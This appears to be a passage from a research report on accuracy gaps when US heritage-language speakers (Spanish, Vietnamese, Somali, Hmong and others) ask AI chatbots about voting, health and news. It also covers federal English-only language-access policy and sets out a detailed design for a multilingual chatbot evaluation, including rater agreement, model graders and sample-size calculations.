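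Other inferences are only analogies. The 11-point difference in belief among Latinos and the 16-point gap in answers in the voting audit measure different things, and neither predicts the other. People may trust a chatbot less than a relative because it is a machine, or more because it has no stake in family disputes. The trials of fact-checks don't show that a chatbot's correction would work as well, particularly for someone who considers fact-checkers "socialist". Community research on AI by Advancing Justice – AAJC reports that chatbot use affects age groups differently and can damage relationships between generations, but it covers people's experiences rather than the accuracy of the answers.

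A chatbot could make checking easier by letting the Vietnamese-speaking voter ask about her aunt's claim that registration has closed without challenging her aunt in front of the family. If the answer is right, she can still register. Her relatives will go on believing the claim unless she shares the answer with them, which many of the people in these interviews avoid doing.

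## Which communities bear the gaps?

Spanish speakers very likely receive the most extra wrong and incomplete answers in total, because they make up about 60% of the people who speak a language other than English at home. Speakers of small languages such as Somali and Hmong may receive more per person, but none of the voting, health or news audits above covers those languages.

The burden on a community also depends on what people do with the answers. A mistake does no harm if nobody asks the question, and little if the user notices it. Four factors matter: how many people ask in the language, how much more often the answers fail than in English, how easily users can check them, and what a mistake costs. A rough formula multiplies them:

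$$\text{burden} = N \times q \times g \times (1 - c) \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who ask in the language, $q is the number of questions each asks in a year, $g$ is the gap in the failure rate, $c$ is the share of failures that users catch, and $h$ is the average harm from a failure they miss. The formula probably understates the burden somewhat, because the most harmful mistakes can be the hardest to notice, like the outdated answer in the late-registration example.

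Studies found the gaps in this section by changing the language of the prompt. The surveys collected answers from people, but none reports on heritage speakers as a group.

### How many people ask

Surveys measure who uses chatbots much better than which language people type in. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 US adults.

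| Share of adults who use chatbots | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian (English speakers only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 46% | 49% | 49% | 70% |
| Every day | 20% | 26% | 24% | 47% |
| To search for information | 39% | 41% | 42% | 66% |
| For medical advice | 18% | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| For news | 10% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| For emotional support or advice | 7% | 13% | 15% | 17% |

Hispanic adults are about as likely as White adults to use chatbots, but a larger share of them use chatbots for news. This matters because false news claims are one area where some audits found that chatbots gave worse answers in languages other than English.

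The Asian figures represent English speakers only, so they leave out many of the people who would depend on answers in Vietnamese or Korean. If, for example, 70% of Vietnamese speakers with very good English use chatbots, and the rate among the other 55.6% of Vietnamese speakers is unknown, the overall rate could be anywhere from 31% to 87%. Missing data on these communities is an old problem. Chong, Ali and colleagues (2022) reviewed research from the pandemic in *Social Media Use and Misinformation Among Asian Americans During COVID-19* and found that national datasets on social media often left Asian Americans out entirely.

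KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults at almost the same time and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Use for physical health didn't differ by race or ethnicity, but 19% of Hispanic adults had used it for mental health, compared with 12% of White adults. Only 75 of the interviews were in Spanish. If those 75 people used AI for health at the average rate, the poll included about 24 users interviewed in Spanish, far too few to describe separately.

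Neither publication reports chatbot use by birthplace or conversation language. Multiplying the 49% for Hispanic adults by the number of Spanish speakers would therefore give a misleading value for $N$. Many Hispanic adults speak only English, and many bilingual people may ask all their questions in English.

### How often answers fail

The table lists the size of each community and what researchers have measured. "Practical questions" are about voting, health or claims in the news. "Not measured" means none of the studies above compared the language with English. The sizes for Arabic, Korean, Somali and Hmong are approximate.

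| Home language | Speakers | Limited English proficiency | Gap on practical questions | Gap on exams or reading tests | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 44.9 million | 41.1% | 16 points fewer complete voting answers | 0.2–1.9% lower on exams | Good for voting, weak for health |
| Chinese | 3.8 million | 52% (2019) | None to small for health; 9 points more false claims repeated | 0.4–2.3% lower on exams | Fair, but nothing on American rules |
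| Tagalog | 2.0 million | 30% (2019) | Not measured | 13 points lower in reading | Weak: one small 2024 model |
| Vietnamese | 1.5 million | 55.6% | Not measured | 4 points lower in reading | Weak |
| Arabic | Over 1 million | 35% (2019) | None to small for health | 0.4–3.4% lower on exams | Fair for health, nothing on American rules |
| Hindi | Over 1 million | 14.8% | Worse than English in one older health test | 0.6–3.4% lower on exams | Fair for exams, weak otherwise |
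| Korean | About 1 million | – | Not measured | 0.4–3.0% lower on exams | Fair for exams only |
| Somali | Under half a million | – | Not measured | 53 points lower in reading | Weak: one small 2024 model |
| Hmong | Under half a million | – | Not measured | Not measured | None |

The best evidence on answers in Vietnamese comes from reading tests and multiple-choice tasks. Chinese speakers are the second-largest group in the table, but the studies in Chinese cover medical facts and rumors, not deadlines or eligibility.

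The 53-point gap in Somali is a poor estimate of what a user of a leading chatbot would see today, because the strongest models have nearly closed the exam gap in Yoruba, another African language with little digital text. If those models have improved as much in Somali, each person who uses them may face only a modest gap. Someone using a free or older model could still face a very large one.

### Who can check an answer

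The share of a community with limited English proficiency is a reasonable first estimate of how many people would struggle to check an answer in English. People without that difficulty can be unsure too, and in an older KFF poll, 56% of adults weren't confident that they could tell whether information from chatbots was true. For someone who reads only Spanish or Somali, the easiest check is often an official page in that language or a staff member who speaks it, and the federal government has been cutting back on both since 2025.

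In March 2025 President Trump declared English the official language of the United States in Executive Order 14224. The order revoked a policy from 2000 that required federal agencies to make their programs accessible to people with limited English proficiency. Migration Policy Institute's *Shifting Priorities* points out that agencies could still offer translated documents and other services. The order left that decision to the head of each agency.

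Later instructions pushed agencies to offer fewer language services. In July 2025 the attorney general sent agencies a memo, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), which also suspended LEP.gov, a federal website on language access. The department's announcement, *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order*, listed minimizing "non-essential multilingual services" as one aim. According to *DOJ Language Access Guidance* (2025), a summary by the advocacy group Family Voices, agencies were to consider working only in English where the law allows it, use AI and machine translation to save money, and put disclaimers on translated material. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reported that the government's own translation guide warns against relying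 on machine translation alone.

By January 2026, agencies had discontinued or paused multiple resources for people who don't speak English, according to The Washington Times (2026). Quintero Bonilla's *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes* (2026) reported that in July the Department of Homeland Security withdrew 2011 guidance that had helped the organizations it funds identify which languages people needed and how to serve them. In November the Justice and Education departments withdrew seven civil rights documents, including protections for students learning English, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

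The Justice Department went further on November 12, 2026, when it issued guidance stating that "Agencies should strive to operate solely in English." Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026) quotes that line from another outlet. The guidance encourages agencies to phase out multilingual materials, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration directs federal agencies to move to English-only, ditch foreign-language materials* (2026). The public can comment until January 11, according to Williams's *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (2026).

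The order and the 2025 memo bind only federal agencies, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act still applies to states, schools and other bodies that take federal money, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* emphasizes. Hospitals and other health care providers must still offer language services under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, according to KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*. State and local language laws also remain in force. But many language-access requirements are regulations rather than statutes, so a presidential administration can change them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* explains.

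### Does the policy make people rely more on machines?

The loss of human-translated federal information probably makes people rely more on machines, though none of these reports measures this effect. Someone who can no longer find a Vietnamese page about Social Security has to ask a relative, pay for help, use machine translation on the English page or ask a chatbot. If an agency still offers the page in Vietnamese but uses machine translation to produce it, people rely on machine output without choosing to.

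Removing official pages could also make the chatbot's answer worse, because models that search the web would lose a reliable source in that language, which could create a data void. Machine-made official pages would be a weaker check on a chatbot, because two similar systems may make the same mistake. If both translate two different legal terms as the same Vietnamese word, the page will seem to confirm the chatbot's error.

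The federal changes should affect questions about voting less, because counties and states run elections and the Voting Rights Act is a statute that an executive order can't repeal. The risk is larger for questions about immigration, federal benefits and disaster aid.

In September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, an AI-powered site, and the president ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with it (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). Such a system could make up for some of the lost pages if it gave reliable answers in many languages, but it would widen the gap in service if it worked well only in English.

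### What a mistake costs

The evidence of harm consists mostly of examples. Laura Zommer, co-founder of Factchequeado, told Padmanabhan (2026) that Meta's chatbot had twice answered in Spanish that the 2026 midterms were on November 4 instead of November 3 (*Voters Confront Flood of AI Misinformation Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms*). Anyone who waited until November 4 to vote would have been too late. That mistake was easy to catch because the right date was on posters and in the news. If a chatbot leaves out a document that a voter needs, the omission is harder to notice and can also keep her from voting.

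A misunderstood question on a benefits form can make someone lose the benefit, as Nextgov notes. Losing the same payment does more harm to a family without savings, so $h$ depends on income as well as the type of error.

The mistake may also harm other people. Chong and colleagues describe how Korean restaurants lost customers after a rumor that a flight attendant with COVID-19 had eaten at a restaurant in Los Angeles' Koreatown. A chatbot that repeated such a rumor in Korean would harm restaurant owners who had never used it. The formula counts this harm only if $h$ includes harm to people other than the user.

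### Two ways to rank the same gaps

This example uses invented numbers to compare a large Spanish-speaking group that has a moderate gap with a small Somali- or Hmong-speaking group that has a large one.

| | Spanish | Somali or Hmong |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask in the language (illustrative) | 4,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Practical questions per person per year (illustrative) | 10 | 10 |
| Additional failures per 100 questions (illustrative) | 15 | 40 |
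| Share of failures that users miss (illustrative) | 50% | 80% |
| Additional failures missed, total | 3,000,000 | 160,000 |
| Additional failures missed, per person | 0.75 | 3.2 |

The Spanish group misses about 19 times as many additional failures in total as the small-language group, but each person in the small group misses more than four times as many as each person in the Spanish group. Better data on the gap probably wouldn't change the ranking by total. Even if every additional answer in the small language failed and nobody noticed, the total would be 500,000, still a sixth of the Spanish figure. The ranking per person is much less certain, because it depends on inputs that nobody has measured for Somali or Hmong.

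The choice of ranking affects where money goes. Halving the gap would prevent 1.5 million missed failures in Spanish and 80,000 in the small language. If the cost were the same for both, a developer who looked only at totals would choose Spanish, and would probably do so again the next year. Small communities would rarely come first, however bad the answers they received. It seems fairer to require a minimum standard in every language a company says it supports, and to use totals to decide on improvements beyond that.

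These figures include only the failures that a user would have avoided in English. In the voting audit, 29% of the English answers also failed, so closing the gap would still leave almost two-thirds of the Spanish failures.

The formula also understates the harm when a model is unusable. If a chatbot's Hmong is so poor that people stop trying to use it, $N$ and the calculated burden both fall toward zero, even though the community has lost access to the tool altogether.

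### Differences within a community

Age affects both who asks chatbots questions and who needs the answers. Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly three-quarters of adults aged 65 or older, and a majority of those aged 50 to 64, never use them. Young people use them far more. About six in ten Black or Hispanic teenagers have used chatbots for help with schoolwork, according to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*.

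Older immigrants may get few wrong answers from chatbots directly and more through children or grandchildren who look things up for them. A survey that only asked older immigrants whether they use chatbots themselves would miss these secondhand answers.

In the KFF poll, 21% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. Among people who used AI for health, 38% of those under 30 said a major reason for using it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 or older.

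Income and education also matter. Among people who use AI for health information and have household incomes below $40,000, about a third said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they did so. People with little schooling may find it harder to spot an answer that doesn't fit their situation, and at least one older model gave worse answers to less educated foreign users.

Researchers disagree about how much immigrant generation matters to the spread of misinformation. Advancing Justice – AAJC lists generation and preferred language among the influences on Asian Americans' susceptibility to it. But in the survey by Bui and colleagues, accidental sharing of false stories hardly varied by generation. Neither result is about reliance on chatbots.

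Literacy in the heritage language may divide a community more sharply than fluency does. A Hmong elder who never learned to read Hmong can't use even a perfect typed answer and needs a spoken one. Her US-raised granddaughter may also be unable to read Hmong but can switch to written English. The table would count both as Hmong speakers, although the granddaughter has many ways to check an answer and the elder has to ask someone.

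### When an imperfect answer is still a gain

A comparison with English isn't always the right one. A woman who reads only Spanish and has no interpreter can't use the better English answer, so her alternative to the Spanish answer is whatever else she can find, which may be nothing.

Let $r$ be the chance of a complete and correct answer and $w$ the chance of a wrong one. If a right answer brings her a benefit $B$ and a wrong one does harm $H$, compared with having no answer, then asking pays off on average when

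$$\frac{H}{B} < \frac{r}{w}$$

In the voting audit, 55% of Spanish answers were complete and 18% were outdated or wrong. If incomplete answers neither help nor hurt, a voter who relies on these answers benefits overall as long as a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a complete answer does good. If every incomplete answer also misleads her, that limit falls to about 1.2 times. For GPT-5.5, which gave complete answers 82% of the time, the limit is at least 4.5 times even if all its incomplete answers mislead.

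The chatbot probably passes this test in Spanish for many everyday questions. It may fail when one mistake could lead to a deportation order or a dangerous dose of insulin, because $H$ is then many times larger than $B$. The small models that Dahir tested in Somali fail mostly because they rarely gave a useful answer, so $r$ was close to zero for three of the four.

Other sources in a user's language may be no better than a chatbot. Chong and colleagues cite a study that found misinformation in 37% of 105 Korean-language YouTube videos about COVID-19. A good chatbot could well do better, although nobody has compared the two on the same questions. People who lack a doctor already turn to weak sources. In a KFF poll, 29% of Hispanic adults said having no regular provider was a major reason they sought health advice on social media, compared with 12% of White adults.

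In KFF's March poll, 92% of those who had asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since people can be satisfied with a wrong answer, and nearly all the interviews were in English. A better sign is that 58% later spoke to a doctor or another provider, who had a chance to correct any wrong answers.

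The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing is weaker when an institution makes it. An agency that removes its Spanish page and then makes this argument is responsible for the lack of an alternative. Similarly, a hospital still owes its patients language services, so it should compare a chatbot's Somali with a qualified interpreter's, even if a patient alone at home at midnight would reasonably accept the chatbot.

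## How should an evaluation for these users be designed?

An evaluation for heritage-language users should test the products they use with the questions they ask, and score each kind of failure separately. None of the audits described so far does all of this. One such evaluation could cover Spanish, Vietnamese and Somali speakers who ask about voting and health. The Spanish part could build on an existing voting audit. Vietnamese speakers often have limited English proficiency, but nobody has measured their gap on practical questions. Somali speakers may have the largest gap of the three groups.

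The evidence below mostly concerns the language of a test or the reliability of its graders. None of these studies recruited heritage speakers as a group, so the roles this section proposes for these speakers are untested.

### Collecting the questions

Clinics, mosques, radio stations and fact-checking services such as Factchequeado already hear people's questions. With consent, their staff could write these down verbatim, keeping the original spelling and mixed languages, and remove personal details. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted election officials, who mainly hear from people who contact an election office, but community groups also hear from people who never do. Some Somali speakers rarely write the language, so the team should record spoken questions too.

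Taking part has to be practical for contributors. Peppin and colleagues describe the difficulties of Aya, an international volunteer project to build multilingual models and data. Power outages cut meetings short, and a group of 35 Burmese volunteers withdrew when civil war broke out. The organizers couldn't send thank-you gifts to contributors in Somalia because the carriers they tried didn't deliver there. A team that recruits in Minneapolis or Houston avoids most of these problems, but it should pay contributors, because a parent who works nights can rarely volunteer. Community groups should also help decide which errors count as serious.

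The test needs several kinds of questions.

| Question set | How to make it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| English first | Write in English, then translate | The language gap on standard questions |
| Heritage language first | Write in Spanish, Vietnamese or Somali, then translate into English | Whether the gap depends on the language a question started in |
| Everyday writing | Have bilingual people rewrite questions with mixed languages, missing accents or phonetic spelling | How much accuracy falls compared with the standard version |
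| Diaspora claims | Collect claims from group chats, radio and YouTube | Whether the model recognizes rumors that rarely appear in English |

The diaspora claims should include true ones. Otherwise a model that calls every claim false would get a perfect score.

### What translation does to a test

A translated question can be wrong, awkward or irrelevant to the people who speak the language. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) checked a sample of 228 questions from the Chinese version of the MMMLU exam for such problems. In two of them, both in world history, the Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions. At that rate, the whole exam would have about 120 such mismatches, but the errors may be concentrated in world history.

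They also had a language model rewrite some of the Chinese questions to sound more natural without changing their content. Accuracy changed by about ten points on questions whose Chinese had followed English wording closely, and by less than two points on the others, so a single correction for translation effects wouldn't work. Reviewers should focus on the sentences that still follow English wording closely.

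Even a perfect translation can test the wrong knowledge. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared machine-translated MMLU with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They ran 29 models on each pair of tests and used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the two tests ranked the models (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

| Locally written test | Agreement in ranking | Variation that the translated exam adds to the explanation |
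|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8% |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.9% |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5%, not significant |

Strong models do well on most tests, so similar rankings prove little. The last column is more informative because it shows how much the translated score helps to predict the local score once model size and reading ability in the language are known. For the Danish exams, which are the closest match to American civic questions, the translated score added almost nothing to the prediction, possibly in part because size and reading ability already predicted the results well.

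In Thellmann and colleagues' evaluation, only the test of Swedish facts required written answers, so either the local content or the format could have caused the weak result. A chatbot asked about county voting rules also has to write answers about local facts, so a good score on a translated exam is weak evidence that those answers will be accurate.

The translation method should depend on the language. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) concludes that leading language models now translate better than the older tools used to translate some popular tests. For Spanish and probably Vietnamese, a model could draft the translation and a bilingual editor could correct it. For Somali, people should translate from scratch, and someone who hasn't seen the original should translate a sample back.

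### Parallel questions or local ones?

Some researchers prefer to ask the same questions in each language, because this isolates the effect of language. Others prefer questions written locally, because a translated test misses what matters to its users. An earlier review cited by Lin and colleagues supports locally written questions, finding that scores on translated tests correlated at 0.47 with local people's judgments, compared with 0.68 for tests written in the language. Peppin and colleagues recommend building both kinds of test.

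The conflict is milder for this test than for most. Calvo Figueras and colleagues' translators rendered the proverbs in TruthfulQA literally, such as the one about eating an apple a day, which kept the questions parallel but made some of them odd in Spanish. The rule for late registration in Ohio, by contrast, is equally relevant to a Somali speaker and an English speaker who both live there, so only the wording needs to suit the language.

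Questions first asked in Somali can also be translated into English to make parallel questions. The English version may then be awkward, so the team should report the gap between languages separately for questions that started in each language. Most of the test can be parallel. The main exception is rumors that make little sense in English, for which the team should check whether the Vietnamese or Somali answer is good enough on its own.

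### Separating language from background

The team can separate the effect of the language from that of the user's apparent background by asking each question in both languages, with and without a sentence about the user. The accuracy figures here are invented.

| Language of the prompt | No background | "I became a citizen last year" |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 66% |
| Vietnamese | 60% | 58% |

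Stating the user's background lowers accuracy by four points in English but only two in Vietnamese, perhaps because a Vietnamese prompt already leads the model to treat the user as an immigrant. To test this, the team could add "I was born in Ohio and I'm practicing my Vietnamese" to some Vietnamese prompts. If accuracy rose, assumptions about the user would be part of the problem. The team should vary the background sentences, since one invented biography can't represent a whole community. For a subset of questions, the team should also supply the same official page in both languages, to see how much of the gap between languages comes from search.

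The main test should use the consumer app with web search on, a new account and the location set to the user's state. Typing every prompt by hand is slow but possible. For example, a test of 780 questions, each asked in English and three other languages, would have 3,120 prompts and take about 104 hours per product at two minutes per prompt. If a team has to use an API instead, it should also run a random sample of the prompts in the app and publish the differences between the two sets of results.

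Researchers should also mix the languages at random and finish testing within a few days. If they finish English in June and start Somali in July, an update to the model could look like a language gap. They should leave the model's temperature, a setting for how random its answers are, at the default. Lowering it makes results look steadier, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that it can also shift the score.

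Repeating each prompt shows whether a failure recurs. When Policy Genome asked about Russian interference in French presidential elections, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in English, Russian and German described recent attacks on likely 2027 candidates, but its French answers left them out in all three rounds. The omission is unlikely to be random, but the question didn't name an election year, which may explain part of the difference. A fixed follow-up question that names the year would help test this. Follow-ups such as "What do I need to bring?" would also make the test more like a real conversation.

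### One score for each kind of failure

Raters should score every answer on five points. The late-registration question shows how they differ.

| Score | What the rater checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the answer say anything that was never true? | She can register online until election day |
| Currency | Does it present an old rule as current? | Registration has closed |
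| Omission | Does it leave out an essential point? | No mention of proof of address |
| Confidence | How sure does it sound? | A wrong deadline with no sign of doubt |
| Refusal | Does it decline a question it could answer? | It only tells her to contact the authorities |

De la Fuente and colleagues gave each practical answer a single code, so an answer that was both outdated and incomplete could count only once. With a separate score for each problem, a developer can see whether to update the sources or make answers more complete.

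To score omissions, raters need a list of essential points for each question, with a source and the date someone last checked it. Election officials should approve the voting lists and clinicians the health lists. The list should mark the points whose omission could keep someone from voting or send them to a hospital, so that a missing office phone number counts less than a missing warning sign.

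An evaluation should report errors both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions the model answered. Otherwise a model could improve its score just by refusing more often.

### Bilingual raters and their mistakes

At least two raters should score each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. The same raters should score both halves of each pair, so they need to read both languages well. They will always know which language they are reading, which could bias them. To measure this bias, the team can delete the deadline from both versions of correct answers and check whether raters catch the omission equally often in English and Somali.

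Rating errors can hide a real gap or create a false one. Suppose 70% of answers are truly correct in both languages. If raters misjudge 5% of the English answers and 15% of the Somali ones, in both directions, the measured accuracy is

$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 68\%$$

in English and

$$0.70 \times 0.85 + 0.30 \times 0.15 = 64\%$$

in Somali. The raters alone have produced a four-point gap.

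This is why agreement between raters should appear for each language and each type of failure. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all answers belong in one category. Thellmann and colleagues had three native speakers per language label 100 test questions as culturally specific or not. In Danish, all three agreed on 84% of the questions, yet kappa was only 0.25. Of the 300 Danish labels, 277 were "culturally specific", so two raters would agree about 86% of the time by chance. Pairs of raters agreed about 89% of the time, only slightly more than chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.88.

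Norwegian had a higher kappa (0.44) than Danish, but its raters were unanimous on just 65% of the questions and its AC1 was 0.60. Anyone who looked only at kappa would have trusted the Norwegian labels more. Dangerous health answers will also be rare, so a team should publish raw agreement and AC1 next to kappa.

### Can a language model do the grading?

Model graders are hardest to trust in languages with few trained raters, where their speed and low cost make them tempting. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used them for such languages. In 23 of these, researchers compared the grader with people or known labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Eight papers reported no check of the grader's judgments. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the review were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, so it offers no evidence on Somali.

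A common criticism of language models as graders is that they judge the same answer differently in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models parallel questions with correct answers in up to 25 languages. The models' judgments had low consistency across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3.

However, this figure has the same weakness as the Danish one. Every answer was correct, so a good grader would put them all in one category. On a reading test that included Spanish and Vietnamese, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.14. Those two numbers imply that its verdicts in two languages differed only about 4% of the time. Verdicts were less consistent in mathematics, where GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers and its verdicts differed about 20% of the time. Fu and Liu also included no wrong answers, so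 a grader that approved everything would have looked perfect.

Other studies compared graders with native speakers:

- In Bashkir, a minority language of Russia, scores from model graders were correlated with those of native speakers for grammar (0.46), but not significantly for whether the text was proper Bashkir (0.16). On that last point the graders even reversed the order of two models, according to *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026).
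- In ten African languages, including Somali, native speakers mostly gave tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, according to *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026). The comparison used only 100 samples.
- GPT-4 had the opposite bias in an earlier study of nine languages that the 2026 review describes. It tended to be too generous, especially in languages with little digital text.

Since the bias can go either way, a team can't fix it by adding a few points to the Somali scores.

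Omissions may be even harder to grade. Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained models to spot uninformative answers, but the models' agreement with people was very low for chatbot-style replies, and many of the models flagged none. Uninformative answers were rare, which makes agreement hard to measure, but a grader that misses them will probably also miss when an answer leaves out a deadline.

A possible workaround is to translate each answer into English and grade the English version. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses a related method to test translation in 29 languages. A model translates a sentence out of English and back, and three graders from different companies compare the two English texts. The graders don't need to know the other language. But translation can repair a confusing Somali sentence or merge two legal terms, so the English version may be better or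 worse than what the user saw.

It is safer to have model graders flag possible problems and people make the final decisions. Before relying on the flags, the team should check a random sample of answers in each language, including some that the graders didn't flag. The graders should come from more than one company, since models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves.

### Asking heritage speakers what a hedge means

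Only the people who read an answer can say how certain it sounds to them, although other raters can judge whether it is correct. A model grader is a poor substitute for these readers. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a grader agreed with a native Swahili speaker 95% of the time on whether English and Swahili answers meant the same thing. In one disagreement, the grader considered "they're still learning" similar to a Swahili phrase that means "it is just childishness", but the native speaker heard a harsher tone.

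Researchers should recruit recent immigrants, bilingual adults and people who grew up in the United States, and analyze each group separately. Each person would see or hear answers in both languages and give the lowest and highest probability that each answer seems to convey. They would then say whether they would act on the answer, check it or ask someone. An audio version is essential for people who understand Somali but don't read it easily.

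Panels of seven to ten people per language, like those of Terranova and colleagues, are too small for this. If individual judgments typically vary by 20 points around the average, a group needs about 60 people to estimate the average to within five points. The team shouldn't exclude people for reading a hedge in an unusual way, because that may be the difference it is looking for. It can use unrelated questions to catch careless participants instead.

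The team can use these judgments to calculate expected calibration error from the confidence readers perceive. A model could turn out to be well calibrated for recent immigrants but overconfident for their children, even though both read the same words.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly in English and 65% in Vietnamese. The team wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. If the questions in the two languages are unrelated, each language needs

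$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

responses. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With 0.70 and 0.65, $n$ is about 1,370 per language.

Parallel questions need fewer, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. What matters is how often the two answers disagree, with one right and the other wrong. If $d$ is the share of pairs that disagree and $\delta$ is the gap, the number of pairs is

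$$n = \frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\bigr)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the gap is five points and a quarter of pairs disagree, this gives about 780 pairs. Of these, the model would answer about 117 correctly only in English and 78 only in Vietnamese. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired data like this, compares these two numbers and ignores the pairs that agree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the standard or "mid-p" version over the exact one, which needs more pairs for the same power.

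| Pairs that disagree | Pairs needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 470 |
| 25% | about 780 |
| 35% | about 1,100 |
| 44% (answers unrelated) | about 1,380 |

A pilot with 100 pairs would give a rough idea of which row applies. The size of the gap affects the number of pairs needed even more. Detecting a ten-point gap takes only about 190 pairs if a quarter of them disagree, so a small community group could run a useful test for large failures.

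Comparing the rates of rare but dangerous errors between languages requires large samples. In the Ramadan medication study, 8.0% of answers in English and 13.8% in Arabic were harmful or contradictory. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 450 unpaired answers per language, over three times as many as the study had.

These calculations cover one comparison. Three languages, two topics and five scores make 30 comparisons, and one or two of them would probably look statistically significant even if no gap existed. The team should name its main comparisons in advance and correct the rest for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can make this correction and calculate the sample sizes.

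### New questions are worth more than repeated answers

Asking 200 questions four times gives 800 answers, but it tells us less than asking 800 questions once. If the sample happens to include many easy questions, repeating them doesn't make it more typical. Miller expresses this by splitting the uncertainty of an average score into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

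Here $n$ is the number of questions and $K$ is the number of answers to each. $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much difficulty varies between questions, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the model's answers to the same question vary. Repeating questions shrinks only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term, while adding questions shrinks both terms.

In Miller's example, difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, so $V_{\text{between}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ averages 1/6. The same 800 answers then give very different precision.

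| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1.8 points |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 8 | 3.2 points |

Someone who treated the 800 answers in the middle row as independent would report 1.8 points and be overconfident. A team makes the same error if it counts one question asked in ten states, or the standard and code-switched versions of a question, as separate questions. On a math test with 250 questions in ten languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one, so the 2,500 answers gave as much information as about 700 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Treating each question and all its versions and repeats as one unit corrects the error.

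Repeating questions is still useful because it shows whether a model gives a user the wrong deadline always or only sometimes. It also takes less work than adding new questions, which need a translation and a reference answer. For this test, a reasonable compromise would be to ask 780 questions once and a random 100 of them three more times.

### What the results should include

The evaluation should report results separately for each language and type of failure, with confidence intervals. For example, a team might report that 65% of Vietnamese voting answers were accurate, with an interval of 62% to 68%. An average across languages can accompany these figures but should never replace them, because it can hide a decline in one language. If Spanish accuracy rose by six points and Somali accuracy fell by five, the average would still improve.

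Readers also need to know:

- the exact product, date, location and search settings
- who wrote, translated and checked the questions, and in which language each began
- how many answers the team excluded, and why
- how well raters agreed in each language
- how results differ between standard and code-switched versions

Excluding a single model can change whether a result is statistically significant. Lin and colleagues found a small average translation effect, but it was no longer significant without GPT-5.4 mini. The scoring program could read only 82.5% of that model's answers because the model sometimes explained its reasoning before choosing an option.

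The team should also say what its score is meant to represent. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second estimate has a wider uncertainty interval, because another sample of questions might have been harder or easier. Users will ask questions that weren't on the test, so the wider interval is the relevant one.

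### English as a baseline or a fixed standard

A comparison with English shows how much a user loses by asking in another language, but not whether either answer is good enough. For this reason, Policy Genome checks facts separately from differences between languages.

A fixed standard instead sets a minimum, such as complete answers to 90% of voting questions. In the 2026 voting audit, Spanish answers could have been complete as often as English ones and still fallen 19 points short of that minimum. But someone has to choose the minimum, and easier questions would make it easier to reach. Election officials, clinicians and community groups should agree on the minimum and the questions before anyone sees the results.

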